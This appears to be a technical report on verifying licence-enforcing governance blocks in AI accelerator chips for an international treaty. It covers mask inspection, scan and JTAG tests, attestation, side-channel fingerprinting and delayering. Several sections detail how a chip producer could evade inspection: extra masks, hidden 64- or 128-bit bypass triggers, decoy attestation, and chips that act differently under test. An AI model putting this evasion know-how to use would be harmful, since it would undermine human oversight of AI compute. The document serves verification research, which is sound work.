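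According to Averroes, an optical inspection of one EUV mask takes three to five hours. If all 89 masks took that long, one machine would need 11 to 19 days to inspect the set, and longer to include the duplicates. Producers would object to the delay. Christopher Progler of Photronics said on the 2025 panel that many customers now worry more about how quickly masks arrive than about their cost. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, the lithographer Harry Levinson calls inspection the biggest technical bottleneck in mask making.

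The newest EUV machines, known as High-NA, could make large chips harder to check because they print only half the usual area at once. A chip as large as the H100 would need two masks, with their images joined along a seam. Germain Fenger of the design-software company Synopsys said in the discussion of mask economics that no tool can load both masks and produce the combined image. Until one exists, the inspector would have to rely on simulation for wires that cross the seam. TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume from 2030. In September 2026 it joined ASML in an effort to introduce larger masks, which could make the seam unnecessary. A pilot line is due by 2031.

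Older manufacturing processes avoid much of this difficulty. Chen and colleagues consider conventional masks good enough at 14 nanometres and above. Mask sets for older processes are also cheaper. Lecture slides by Baas cite a 2016 estimate from AMD's chief technology officer of $2 million for a set at 28 nanometres and $8–10 million at 7. This is another reason to put the governance feature in a separate, simpler processor, which could be made with an older process.

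### Getting into the mask shop

Some chip makers, including TSMC, make their own masks. Others buy them from independent companies such as Photronics or Tekscend, which the Japanese printing firm Toppan carved out in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan’s Second Biggest IPO This Year Priced at Top of Range* (2025). One panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* says in-house shops have an advantage with the most complex corrections because the people who correct the pattern and the people who make the mask need to work closely together. The foundry itself will therefore often make the masks for a leading AI chip.

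When a chipmaker makes its own masks, one company corrects the pattern, writes the mask, inspects it and prints the chips, so an inspector has no outside records to compare with the company's own. An independent mask maker keeps separate order books and archives, so falsifying them would take a second company's help. But customers send their designs in confidence to Photronics, an independent mask maker, and a law or treaty would have to override those contracts. The inspector would also need order records from mask makers that the producer never mentioned. Photronics alone had about 636 customers in fiscal 2025, and any of its eleven factories in Asia, Europe and the United States could receive an order for one extra mask.

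### Keeping track of masks in use

After inspecting a mask, the inspector can seal it in its carrying case and record the seal's number. The seal protects the mask in transit and storage, but it has to be broken for production, and someone could swap or alter the mask whenever the case is open. EUV masks also have to come out for regular cleaning, and Fujimura told the 2025 panel that some pellicles may last only about a week, with a new inspection after each replacement.

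Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose stricter controls for factories that make the guarantee processors in their flexHEG design. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would watch the work continuously, and machines might require approval from the treaty body's representative before making a different design. The machine that exposes the wafers could, for instance, accept only masks on an approved list. A barcode alone would not be enough to identify a mask, since a cheater could copy it. The mask's tiny random flaws, recorded at the first inspection, might serve as a fingerprint that the inspector could check again at unannounced times.

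The lithography machine's log should also record which mask printed each layer of each wafer. A run of 16,000 wafers needs 16,000 good exposures for every layer. If the approved masks for one wiring layer account for only 15,000, some other mask printed that layer on the remaining 1,000 wafers, which hold about 60,000 chips.

Small discrepancies are harder to interpret, because factories sometimes strip off a bad print and expose the wafer again. If that happens to 1% of wafers, a producer could print 160 wafers with a false mask and invent 160 repeat exposures on the real mask to balance the totals. That would yield about 9,600 altered chips, just under the 10,000 that Petrie wants to guard against. To catch this, the inspector would have to match each repeat exposure to a particular wafer and to the measurement that led the factory to reject the first print.

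### Ways around an approved mask set

The cheapest way to cheat is to make one extra mask and use it for part of the production run. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to put a trojan into only some chips, so that taking a few apart proves little about the rest. Even if an EUV mask cost $1 million, it would add only $100 to each of 10,000 chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The mask would also be quick to make, since Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* gives an average turnaround of 11 days for masks at 7 to 11 nanometres.

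If a producer made an extra mask, the machine that wrote it would hold evidence of it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which states would report their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This register could include mask writers, and each writer could log a hash of every file it received. The inspector would then ask the producer to explain any file whose hash didn't match one the producer had committed to. If the producer had a hidden writer or could falsify the log, inspectors would have to rely on sampling finished chips from every lot.

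Legitimate revisions create a similar opening. Designers often scatter spare gates across a chip so that they can fix a mistake by changing a few wiring layers and reusing the other masks. A few new wires could also bypass the governance feature. The producer should therefore make a new commitment for each revision. If each layer has its own branch of the Merkle tree, and the producer reuses the random numbers for unchanged layers, the inspector can see which branches have changed. Even if the wiring changes are small, the inspector has to repeat the checks on the whole governance feature. Foundries can also hold back half-finished wafers and complete them with the revised masks, so the log has to show which revision of each layer went into each lot.

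Some alterations don't change the masks. A mask determines where the foundry implants atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, but machine settings determine which atoms and how many. An inspector could compare the settings recorded for each lot with the approved recipe, and electrical tests could reveal a block that no longer halts its logic. An electron-beam machine can also draw a wire on a wafer without a mask. This is far too slow for a million chips but might be practical for a few wafers. Images of the finished layers would show the extra wire.

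An inspector can't tell from the masks whether someone will later disable the feature with a fuse. But the layout shows which fuses exist and what each one controls, so the inspector can list the permitted settings while checking the design file. Test records should show how the factory set each chip's fuses, and the inspector can read the fuses again on chips collected from customers to catch any later change.

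## Electrical tests through scan chains, JTAG and self-test

Electrical tests can show whether a finished chip's governance feature is still switched on, which inspecting the masks cannot. They are the only hardware check cheap enough to apply to every chip, and producers already own much of the equipment. If the extra tests took a minute per chip, twenty testers could check a million chips in about five weeks.

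Factories developed these tests to find circuits that are missing or broken, however. They work much less well on circuits that someone has added.

### Reaching the circuits inside

Most of a chip's signals never reach its external contacts, so designers build in a port for testing. The usual port is JTAG, which the professional association IEEE specifies in its *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture* (2013). Engineers call this standard by its number, 1149.1.

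A JTAG port typically has four or five pins. Four carry a clock signal, data in, data out, and a signal that steps the port's controller through its sixteen states. The optional fifth resets the controller. The tester shifts in an instruction, one bit per clock tick, and the instruction connects a particular register between the two data pins. The tester can then shift new contents into that register while the old contents come out. On most chips, one instruction selects a 32-bit code that gives the maker, part number and version. That code is a constant in the design, so a non-compliant chip can carry the same one.

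Behind the port there may be thousands of embedded instruments, which are small circuits for measuring, testing or adjusting the rest of the chip. A second standard, IEEE 1687, organises access to them. Larsson, Murali and Zhang (2021), in *Accessing general IEEE Std. 1687 networks via functional ports*, explain how it works. Each instrument can sit behind a one-bit switch on the path between data in and data out. Shifting a 1 into the switch adds the instrument's register to the path, and a 0 leaves it out. To use the first and third of three instruments, the tester opens their switches, leaves the second closed, and then shifts data through only the registers it needs. Some switches sit behind others, so reaching an instrument can take several rounds. (Another standard, IEEE 1838, covers stacked dies.)

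A producer following IEEE 1687 describes the network in a file, and software uses that file to work out which bits to send. The inspector should compare the file with the netlist, because an instrument that the file omits could still be on the chip.

An instrument could copy out the 47-bit allowance and 128-bit nonce of each of Petrie's security blocks, plus one bit showing whether the block has halted its logic. For 10,000 blocks, that comes to 1.76 million bits, which a JTAG port running at 50 million bits a second could deliver in about 35 milliseconds.

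IEEE lists both standards as inactive, 1149.1 since March 2024, because neither was revised within ten years. Revisions are under way, so a regulation that relies on either standard should specify the edition.

### Scan chains and self-test

Scan chains give access to much more of the chip than individual instruments do, because they link its ordinary storage elements into long shift registers. The tester shifts a pattern into the chip, lets the chip run normally for one clock tick, then shifts the result out and compares it with the predicted result. Large chips use many chains at once and need a lot of test data. *A Scalable & Cost Efficient Next-Gen Scan Architecture* (Mangilal, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia mechanism called MATHS that delivers the data over a high-speed link.

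A tester can also quickly count the storage elements in a scan chain by shifting in a single 1 followed by zeros. The number of clock ticks before the 1 comes out is the number of elements. A chain shorter than the reference design's shows that something is missing, but the count can't rule out additions, since a producer can leave extra storage elements off the chain.

Chips can run some tests on themselves. In logic self-test, a small circuit feeds pseudorandom patterns into the scan chains, and another usually compresses the results into one short number called a signature. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) says that memory self-test looks for defects in the chip's memory and can sometimes repair them.

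A correct signature is weak evidence when the producer may be cheating. A random fault has about a one in four billion chance of leaving a 32-bit signature unchanged, but a dishonest designer can search for an alteration that leaves it unchanged. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) proposes defences against such trojans. A simpler trick is to store the expected signature and report it without running the test. The inspector can make both tricks harder by choosing the pattern generator's starting value on the day of the test, so that nobody knows the right signature in advance, and by reading some of the uncompressed results through the scan chains.

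### A test plan for ten thousand blocks

With this access, an inspector can test what Petrie's blocks actually do:

| Test | Correct result | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Power up without a licence and feed changing numbers to every controlled adder | Every allowance is zero and no adder produces a new output | A disabled or bypassed block |
| Present a valid licence for 1,000 operations | The block permits 1,000 operations, then halts | A miswired counter or the wrong public key |
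| Request a nonce, restart the chip, then present the licence for the old nonce | The allowance stays at zero | A block that accepts expired licences |
| Present an accepted licence again | The allowance does not rise | A block that accepts reused licences |
| Change one bit of a valid licence, or sign one with an unapproved key | The allowance stays at zero | A signature checker that lets everything through |

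Petrie's blocks have no clock, so a licence expires only when the block replaces its nonce. The third test includes a restart for this reason.

The second test needs an unusually small licence, because with a normal one the inspector would have to wait twelve hours to see the block halt. A 1,000-operation licence runs out in a moment but exercises only the lowest ten bits of the 47-bit counter. The tester can check the remaining bits through the scan chain by loading a 1 followed by 46 zeros and running the counter for one tick, which should produce a 0 followed by 46 ones.

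Shifting test data through an allowance counter overwrites it, but the reference design's properties forbid any test signal from changing the allowance. The two sides could keep the counters off the scan chains and accept less thorough tests, or they could let scan overwrite a counter provided that leaving scan mode always resets it to zero. Engineers can prove on the netlist that this reset always happens.

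The inspector must also confirm that each block controls the right adder or switch. This takes 28 rounds, compared with 10,000 if the blocks were licensed one by one. The tester numbers the blocks from 1 to 10,000 in 14-digit binary. In the first round, the tester licenses only the blocks whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on, restarting the chip between rounds. After 14 rounds, each adder's record should match its block's number, with 1 for running and 0 for halting. The tester then repeats every round with the opposite group licensed. If a second block can also release an adder, that adder will run in both versions of at least one round. The tester has to supply each adder's inputs directly, so that a halted neighbour doesn't cut off its data.

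A fully working chip should have 10,000 responding blocks, but a chip sold with a faulty region switched off will have fewer. If that region contains 300 blocks, the correct count is 9,700, provided the region's multipliers are also off. The inspector therefore needs a list of which blocks belong to which region.

One central controller with 10,000 output wires could give the same responses as 10,000 separate blocks, so a matching count doesn't prove that the blocks are separate. If they aren't, a thief has to defeat only one circuit. The tester can check for this by using scan to load different data into all 10,000 signature checkers and running them on the same clock tick. A single shared checker could not produce 10,000 different results in one tick.

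The nonces need a separate test for repeats. Collecting one from every block produces 160 kilobytes of data. (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks.) If a rigged generator drew each block's nonces from a list of a billion, a tester who restarted the chip 1,000 times would collect ten million nonces and could expect about five repeats within individual blocks. An owner who wanted to reuse old licences would need a much shorter list, so finding no repeats is good evidence against this kind of rigging. It doesn't rule out a generator that starts repeating nonces only after a signal from the producer. A thousand restarts would take too long for every unit, so this test is better suited to a sample.

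### What fault coverage measures

Chip makers commonly judge their scan patterns by stuck-at fault coverage. The stuck-at model treats each defect as a connection that stays permanently at 0 or 1. To find out whether an AND gate's output is stuck at 0, for example, the tester sets both inputs to 1 and looks for a 1 at the output. Software called an automatic test pattern generator goes through the netlist and, for each possible fault, looks for a pattern that would produce a wrong value and carry it to a storage element the tester can read. The coverage is

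faults the patterns detect ÷ all faults on the list

For one of Petrie's 9,000-gate blocks, with three connections per gate and two possible faults per connection, the list would have 54,000 faults, and 99% coverage would leave 540 undetected. Other fault models cover broken transistors, wires that touch and signals that arrive late.

High coverage is strong evidence that the listed circuits are present. If a producer left out a signature checker or replaced it with something simpler, the chip would give wrong outputs for many of the test patterns. A substitute would have to compute nearly everything the real checker computes to pass patterns the producer couldn't predict, so the producer would have little reason to build one. The inspector should use the agreed netlist to generate the patterns independently, because a producer could supply a set that avoids the altered parts.

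The same figure provides almost no information about added circuitry, because the fault list comes from the reference design. A hidden circuit of 100 gates has around 600 possible stuck-at faults, none of them on the list, so the patterns could reach 100% coverage without ever switching the circuit on. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) gives this as a reason why automatically generated patterns may miss a trojan.

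For example, the producer could add a second public key alongside the authoriser's, and every test in the plan would still pass. The extra key matters only when someone presents a licence signed with the matching private key, and only the producer can make such a licence. If the producer instead replaced the authoriser's key, the authoriser's licences would fail and the inspector would notice immediately.

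### The odds of finding a hidden condition

Suppose a chip ignores its licences whenever a certain secret 64-bit number appears in its input data. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible numbers. A tester that tried a billion random ones every second for a year would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ attempts. Its chance of hitting the right number would be

3.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 0.17%

or roughly one in 600.

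A thousand testers working on a thousand chips with the same bypass would together have about an 82% chance of triggering it. But a circuit that recognises a fixed 64-bit number needs only about 100 gates. With about 100 more, the producer could use a 128-bit number, which would leave the testers with practically no chance.

Testers can do better than random numbers if the trigger is an unusual event in the processor, such as a particular error arriving while an earlier one is still pending. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, tried this on small open-source processors. They simulated one processor, noted which signals seldom changed, and had a language model write programs to cause the rare events behind those signals. They ran the programs in simulations of two other processors, whose designs they treated as secret. In both, the programs set off more than 80% of the triggers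 built from the rarest 5% of events. An accelerator is far larger, and a programmer can't work out a secret number from the design of a similar chip. Still, such programs would force a cheater to use less obvious triggers.

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, concludes that neither fault tests nor functional tests can give complete assurance unless testers try every possible sequence of inputs. That is infeasible for a modern chip. Power and timing measurements have an advantage because an added circuit can affect them before anyone triggers it.

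### What a signed answer proves

Attestation lets an inspector query a chip remotely. The inspector sends a fresh random number. The chip combines it with facts such as its serial number, firmware version or fuse settings, and signs the result with a private key stored inside it. The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key, usually relying on a certificate in which the producer vouches for that key. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

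This can reveal outdated firmware, or two chips that report the same serial number, while the chips are in a customer's data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could report their locations reliably enough for owners to show that they still have the chips.

However, a valid signature proves only that something with access to the private key produced it. A producer could put the same key and signing circuit in a chip without the governance feature, or keep a copy of the key on a server and sign the answers there. The certificate doesn't help if the producer is cheating. The circuit that reports "feature enabled" may also be a decoy. Petrie's main design can't sign anything because its blocks hold only a public key, so the evidence for those blocks has to come from their behaviour and circuitry.

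Attestation is more useful for extending an earlier inspection. If each chip generates its own private key, the inspector can record the matching public key during the final test. A valid signature from a data centre a year later indicates that the same chip is there, provided nobody has copied the key. That condition is hard to meet. O'Gara and colleagues say that the attackers could include states, and they call robust protection against tampering essential. Even if the key is safe, the signature doesn't show that the rest of the chip is unchanged, so the inspector should still bring some chips back for a full test.

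### Locked test ports

Inspectors and attackers want the same access to a chip. *Self-HWDebug* (2024) covers hardware weaknesses including test and debugging ports without proper access controls (CWE-1191). On Petrie's chips, an unprotected port might let an attacker refill the allowances or keep a "halt" signal off.

Designers therefore usually restrict the ports before sale. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes the simplest method, which is to leave the scan chain's contacts unconnected when packaging the chip. Designers can instead use fuses, protection bits or passwords, but someone with enough time and physical access can still defeat these. If the producer leaves the contacts unconnected or permanently disables the port, the inspector can run scan tests only before that point. The inspector can then no longer scan chips collected from customers, which is a serious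 loss.

The usual compromise is authenticated access, in which the port stays locked until someone proves they have permission to use it. The chip sends a random number, the inspector returns a signature on it, and the chip checks the signature against a built-in public key before opening the port for one session. For a treaty, the chip could require signatures from both the inspector and the producer, so that neither could open the port alone. Opening the port should clear every allowance, and closing it should force a restart. The chip could also grant the inspector a lower, read-only level of access to the blocks. Authenticated access adds another circuit to verify, and a second key hidden in the lock would be as hard to find as one hidden in a security block.

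Locking the JTAG pins may not be enough, because a chip's ordinary data connections can also give access to its test circuits. Larsson and colleagues built hardware that reaches an IEEE 1687 network this way. IEEE's *Standard for the Application of Interfaces and Controllers*, still in progress, would standardise this for common connections such as I2C and SPI. The inspector should trace every route to the test circuits in the netlist and confirm that each one passes through the lock.

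### Who should run the tests

If the producer runs the tests and sends the results, the inspector has only the producer's word that the results came from a real chip. Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer should test every guarantee processor in their flexHEG design, ideally an international body, several member states or both. They suggest assigning chips from each production line to testing facilities at random, so that a dishonest manufacturer could not send bad chips to a friendly facility. About one finished device in 1,000 would go through much longer tests, including fuzzing, which feeds a device unexpected inputs. Testers would also check that the device disables itself when someone tampers with it.

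The same division would work for accelerators. Every unit could get the five licence tests, a count of its blocks and a set of scan patterns, while a sample went through the 28 rounds and the thousand restarts. The inspector should test the chips after the last planned fuse setting and then seal them.

The inspector should own the tester and its software, but the socket that holds the chip has to fit that particular model, so it will probably come from the producer. Electronics in the socket could alter the signals, so the inspector should insist on plain wiring or build a copy. The producer may worry that the inspector's tester will extract design secrets. To address this, each side could record all the traffic between tester and chip, or both could contribute to the random numbers that select the test patterns, so that neither can choose them alone.

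### Chips that behave differently under test

A chip could behave correctly during an inspection but not in ordinary use. It might detect that the test port is open, for example, or that a licence has an unusually small allowance. The inspector can reduce the differences between testing and ordinary use. Small licences should have the same format as full ones, and the authoriser should sometimes issue them to ordinary customers. Some tests should run normal AI software with the port locked, to check that it works on a licensed chip and fails on an unlicensed one. Since a hidden condition might depend on the chip's age or total use, the inspector should also retest chips that have spent months in data centres, without announcing which ones in advance.

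The inspector can also use the reference design to list every circuit that receives a test-mode signal and prove that the blocks enforce the same rules whether that signal is on or off. The proof holds for the chip if the chip matches the reference, but a foundry could have added a connection that the netlist doesn't show.

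## Comparing power, timing and emissions with known-good chips

A circuit that a foundry secretly adds has physical effects. Extra transistors leak a little current even when idle, and a wire with an extra gate attached takes slightly longer to switch from 0 to 1. Current also produces heat and a magnetic field. Careful measurements might therefore reveal a hidden circuit even if the chip has never given a wrong answer. They might also reveal circuits that are missing or have moved. Engineers call these effects side channels, and call the pattern that identifies a chip design its fingerprint.

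### How to build a fingerprint

Most later work builds on the method that Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) set out in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. The inspector takes a few chips from the run, has each one perform the same tasks, and records its power use. The inspector then takes those chips apart layer by layer, destroying them, to check whether they match the reference design. If they do, the recordings show how genuine chips behave, and the inspector can compare every other chip's power use with the recordings without damaging the chip.

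A chip's power use has two parts:

power = (energy per switch × switches per tick × ticks per second) + (leakage current × voltage)

A dormant circuit hardly ever switches, so it adds mainly to the chip's leakage. Slowing the clock reduces the power used in switching and makes the leakage easier to see.

An inspector can average out measurement noise by repeating a measurement thousands of times, but process variation is much harder to deal with. Transistors vary slightly in width and in the number of atoms implanted in them. Leakage is very sensitive to these differences, so two genuine chips can draw noticeably different currents however often the inspector measures them.

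The statistical model looks for combinations of measurements that vary less than the measurements themselves. Suppose that on genuine chips, two neighbouring regions each leak between 9 and 11 watts, but the two figures never differ by more than 0.05 watts. A chip that leaked 10.3 watts in one region and 10.0 in the other would have an ordinary total, but the difference would be six times the normal maximum.

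The University of New Mexico lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III ECE 525 Seminal Trojan Detection Method* (2017) describe the first tests of the method. The tests used simulated encryption circuits with process variation of up to 7.5% and trojans that took up 0.01% to 10% of the circuit. Agrawal and colleagues could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They added that engineers would have to change how they design chips to find even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

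### Why one altered block disappears

For Petrie's security blocks, the share of the chip that changes depends greatly on how the producer cheats:

| Change | Transistors added or removed | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all 10,000 blocks | 400 million | 1 in 200 |
| Add ten transistors to every block | 100,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Leave out one block | 40,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Add a circuit that recognises a secret 128-bit number | 800 | 1 in 100 million |
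| Replace the public key in every block | None | None |

*A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) reports that a trojan's effect on the supply current becomes negligible when the trojan makes up about 0.1% of the circuit. All the blocks together are five times that size, and a single block is 1/2,000 of it.

Even the missing 0.5% would be hard to see on one chip. Suppose an idle accelerator leaks 50 watts, genuine chips vary by 5% (2.5 watts), and leakage is proportional to the number of transistors. Leaving out every block would save 0.25 watts, a tenth of the normal variation. Averaging helps, because the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of chips. With 5,000 suspect chips and 5,000 genuine ones, the error in the difference between the two averages would be

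2.5 × √(2 ÷ 5,000) = 0.05 watts

so the missing blocks would stand out by five times the error. If each suspect chip lacked only one block, the saving would be 25 microwatts, and the same confidence would take 500 billion chips in each group.

The calculation also makes the method look more effective than it is. Five thousand accelerators come from at least four lots, and lots differ from one another even when no feature is missing. Averaging across chips doesn't remove those differences. A producer could also fill the empty space with dummy transistors that leak about as much as the missing blocks would have.

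For missing blocks, it is better to compare a chip with itself. The inspector can measure the chip's power while the blocks are idle, and again while all 10,000 are checking signatures. Process variation mostly cancels out, and a chip without the blocks would show no increase. But the licence tests already expose missing blocks with less effort. Fingerprints are attractive mainly because they might expose additions, which those tests miss. The additions that matter most are in the lower rows of the table.

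### Measuring a small area at a time

An altered block makes up a much larger share of the area around it than of the whole chip. If an inspector could measure one ten-thousandth of the chip separately, one block would make up about 0.5% of that area.

One way to do this is to measure the current at several supply contacts at once. The UNM slides describe a 2010 experiment in which Jim Aarestad and colleagues used 45 real chips, made with a 65-nanometre process, that could imitate a trojan by drawing a little extra current at a chosen spot. They plotted the currents at four contacts against each other in pairs and flagged a chip if it fell outside the normal range in any of the six plots. They found more trojans after correcting for differences in wiring resistance. The extra currents ranged from 8 to 62 microamps, which includes the roughly 30 microamps that one security block would leak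 at 0.8 volts in the example above. However, the test area was about 0.2 square millimetres, some 4,000 times smaller than an H100. An accelerator has thousands of supply contacts, but its package joins them together, so the inspector would probably have to measure the currents before packaging.

False alarms would also add up. The limits in that experiment were set three standard deviations either side of the mean, which would normally exclude 0.27% of genuine chips. Across six plots, the limits could exclude up to 1.6%, or 16,000 chips in a run of a million.

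Sensors inside the chip can sit closer to the altered circuit. A common type is the ring oscillator, a small loop of gates that switches back and forth continuously. An added circuit slightly changes the supply voltage around it, which changes the speed of nearby oscillators. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, put 60 ring oscillators on each of 24 FPGA boards. Adding an idle 64-bit circuit that took up 0.32% of the FPGA changed the period of the nearest oscillator by 150 picoseconds and the others by about 20. Periods could differ by more than 500 picoseconds between two genuine boards, and by more than 200 within a single board.

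Lecomte and colleagues therefore stopped judging individual chips and compared the averages of groups. Their score was the share of altered groups they flagged minus the share of genuine groups they wrongly flagged. For the 64-bit circuit, the score reached 100%, which means no misses and no false alarms. For an 8-bit circuit, it exceeded 80% but never reached 100%, and it stayed below 20% with the usual statistical threshold. An electromagnetic probe outside the chip reached 98% for the 64-bit circuit but did much worse on smaller ones. These scores are somewhat inflated because the success-rate test used only 19 boards and the larger groups shared some of them.

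Comparing group averages works only if the producer altered most of the chips in the group. If a foundry printed one wafer in a lot of 25 with a false mask, the 150-picosecond shift in that wafer's chips would move the lot's average by only 6 picoseconds. The inspector should therefore average the chips from each wafer separately, which requires reliable records of where each chip came from. Lecomte and colleagues recommend more than 100 chips, but a wafer holds only about sixty accelerators, so the averages would be less precise than they intended.

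Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2024), in *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, tried a different sensor on a real 65-nanometre encryption chip. They laid a grid of wires across its top two metal layers, with switches that could form parts of the grid into coils of different sizes. The coils picked up the magnetic field from the circuits below. The chip had 28,806 logic cells and four trojans, each taking up between 1.14% and 7.57% of the cells. The coils detected all four trojans within ten milliseconds, and Wang and colleagues could also locate them. They did not report a false-alarm rate.

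Even the smallest of these trojans took up more than twice the share of its chip that all of Petrie's blocks would take up in an accelerator. The coils also detected the trojans only while they were active, and a bypass that waits for a secret number stays inactive throughout an inspection. Permanent sensors might detect the bypass when someone uses it in a data centre, but switching a few gates produces a very weak signal.

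The grid's switches took up another 5% of the chip, ten times the share of the security blocks. At the same density, an accelerator with 20 billion gates would need about 11 million sensor positions. The producer would also make the sensors, so the inspector would have to check them too. Wang and colleagues suggest examining the top two layers of some chips, or having a trusted foundry add those layers.

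Some evidence suggests that on-chip sensors still work with smaller transistors. Pintur (2025), in *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, used ring oscillators on 28-nanometre devices and correctly classified every device in a test with one standard trojan. But nobody appears to have published a test on a chip close to the size of an AI accelerator. Accelerators have roughly 700,000 times as many gates as Wang's chip and use much newer processes, in which transistors tend to vary more.

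### Measuring delays

Measuring delays has an advantage over measuring total power, because an extra gate slows the wire it sits on by the same amount whether the chip has a thousand gates or 20 billion. But the affected wire is hard to find. The UNM slides describe an early simulation in which Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris needed 10,432 path delays to characterise one small encryption circuit. An accelerator has far too many paths to measure them all.

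An inspector of Petrie's blocks could start by timing the paths from each block to the adder or switch it controls. A bypass that overrides the "halt" signal would normally need an extra gate there, which might add about ten picoseconds of delay. Variation on a single chip could hide a delay that small, but averaging the same path over many chips would reveal it if the producer had altered all of them. A bypass elsewhere, such as one that writes a full allowance into the counter, would leave these paths unchanged.

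### Doing without known-good chips

Much recent research tries to avoid using known-good chips. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) calls methods that depend on them impractical in modern supply chains. Those methods are impractical for someone who buys a finished chip and knows nothing about its design, but a treaty inspector would have an agreed reference design and the right to take some chips apart. Still, methods that need fewer known-good chips would save money and give the inspector a second check.

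The inspector can replace the known-good chips with a simulation of the reference design. *LASCA* describes how to do this using delays. A tester raises the clock speed until a path starts to give wrong answers, which reveals the path's delay. A neural network learns how the measured delays normally relate to the ones the designers calculated. The method detected close to 90% of trojans, though only in simulation. As with the simulation of mask printing, the inspector would depend on a model that a dishonest foundry could falsify.

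Another approach is to compare parts of the same chip. Yoshimizu's *Hardware Trojan Detection By Symmetry Breaking In Path Delays* proposes measuring delays in circuits that should be identical and looking for one that differs. This suits a chip with 10,000 copies of one block, where it could expose a few altered copies. But it would miss a change to the master drawing, as would comparing repeated parts of a mask. Copies with different layouts or surroundings would also have different delays even without tampering.

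Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, looked for signs of a trojan in a single circuit's own emissions. They recorded 500 traces from an encryption circuit with an always-on trojan and 500 without it, split them into time windows of various lengths, and counted how many statistical clusters the signal formed. The number of clusters changed considerably with window length when the trojan was absent, but stayed lower and steadier when it was present, at about three for the middle range of lengths. They tested only one trojan and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. An accelerator that repeats the same matrix multiplication might also produce a steady signal without a trojan, so a steady cluster count might not indicate a trojan there.

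*Silicon Echoes* (Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) instead analyses a chip's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, which depends on the chip's physical layout as well as its activity. *ChipletQuake* (2025) puts a similar sensor on one die to detect changes in the dies beside it. This method might help check any security blocks hidden in the memory stacks, but it still needs an earlier measurement of a genuine package for comparison.

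### How a producer could exploit the method

A producer that chose the reference chips could make the test almost useless without altering any of them. If it supplied genuine chips that varied unusually widely, the model would classify a wider range of measurements as normal. The inspector should therefore choose the reference chips and take some from every lot.

A careful designer can also keep a trojan's effects within the normal range. In *Silicon Demonstration of Hardware Trojan Design and Detection in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2017) built two trojans that leaked a secret key through tiny changes in a radio signal. They measured 40 real chips and showed that ordinary production tests could not detect either trojan, because the changes stayed within the margins the specification allowed for process variation.

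Some genuine chips will also fail to match the reference. Leakage depends on which faulty regions the producer has switched off, so the inspector has to compare chips with the same fuse settings. Leakage also varies with temperature. Transistors change as they age, and Lecomte and colleagues warn that this may be why a used chip doesn't match. An inspector rechecking chips from data centres would need a reference made from genuine chips of similar age.

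Fingerprints may be most useful for deciding which chips to examine more closely. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) proposes this role for power measurements on microcontrollers, which are small, simple processors. The paper notes that taking a device apart and analysing it requires days to weeks, so laboratories can do it only for small samples. An inspector able to take apart 100 accelerators might pick some at random and others for their unusual measurements. The random ones are essential because a chip with a few hundred extra transistors would probably produce normal measurements.

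## Taking chips apart and imaging their layers

A few hundred extra transistors may not show up in an accelerator's power use, but an electron microscope can show each of them. The laboratory has to strip the chip down first, which destroys it (X-ray methods can leave a chip usable but have their own limits). The resulting evidence doesn't depend on what the chip is doing, because a dormant bypass has the same transistors and wires as an active one. A substituted public key adds no transistors, but it appears as a different pattern of connections to power and ground.

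### From a sealed package to a stack of images

Laboratories first open the package. They mostly dissolve plastic packages with acid, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished devices. If a metal lid covers several dies, they can mill it off. They often destroy one chip by cutting straight down through it, because the cut edge shows the material and thickness of every layer, which helps them choose how to remove the layers from the next chip.

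Delayering means removing a chip's layers one at a time. Technicians can start at the front, reaching the thick upper wires first and the transistors last. They image each layer, then remove it with liquid chemicals, polishing or ion beams.

They can also start at the back of the chip. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, ground the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres and removed the rest with xenon difluoride, a gas that stops etching at the insulation between the transistors. They then milled through the wiring with argon ions, using ultraviolet light from the surface to judge when to stop. The gas also removes the transistors' fins, so an inspector has to record anything the fins might show before using it.

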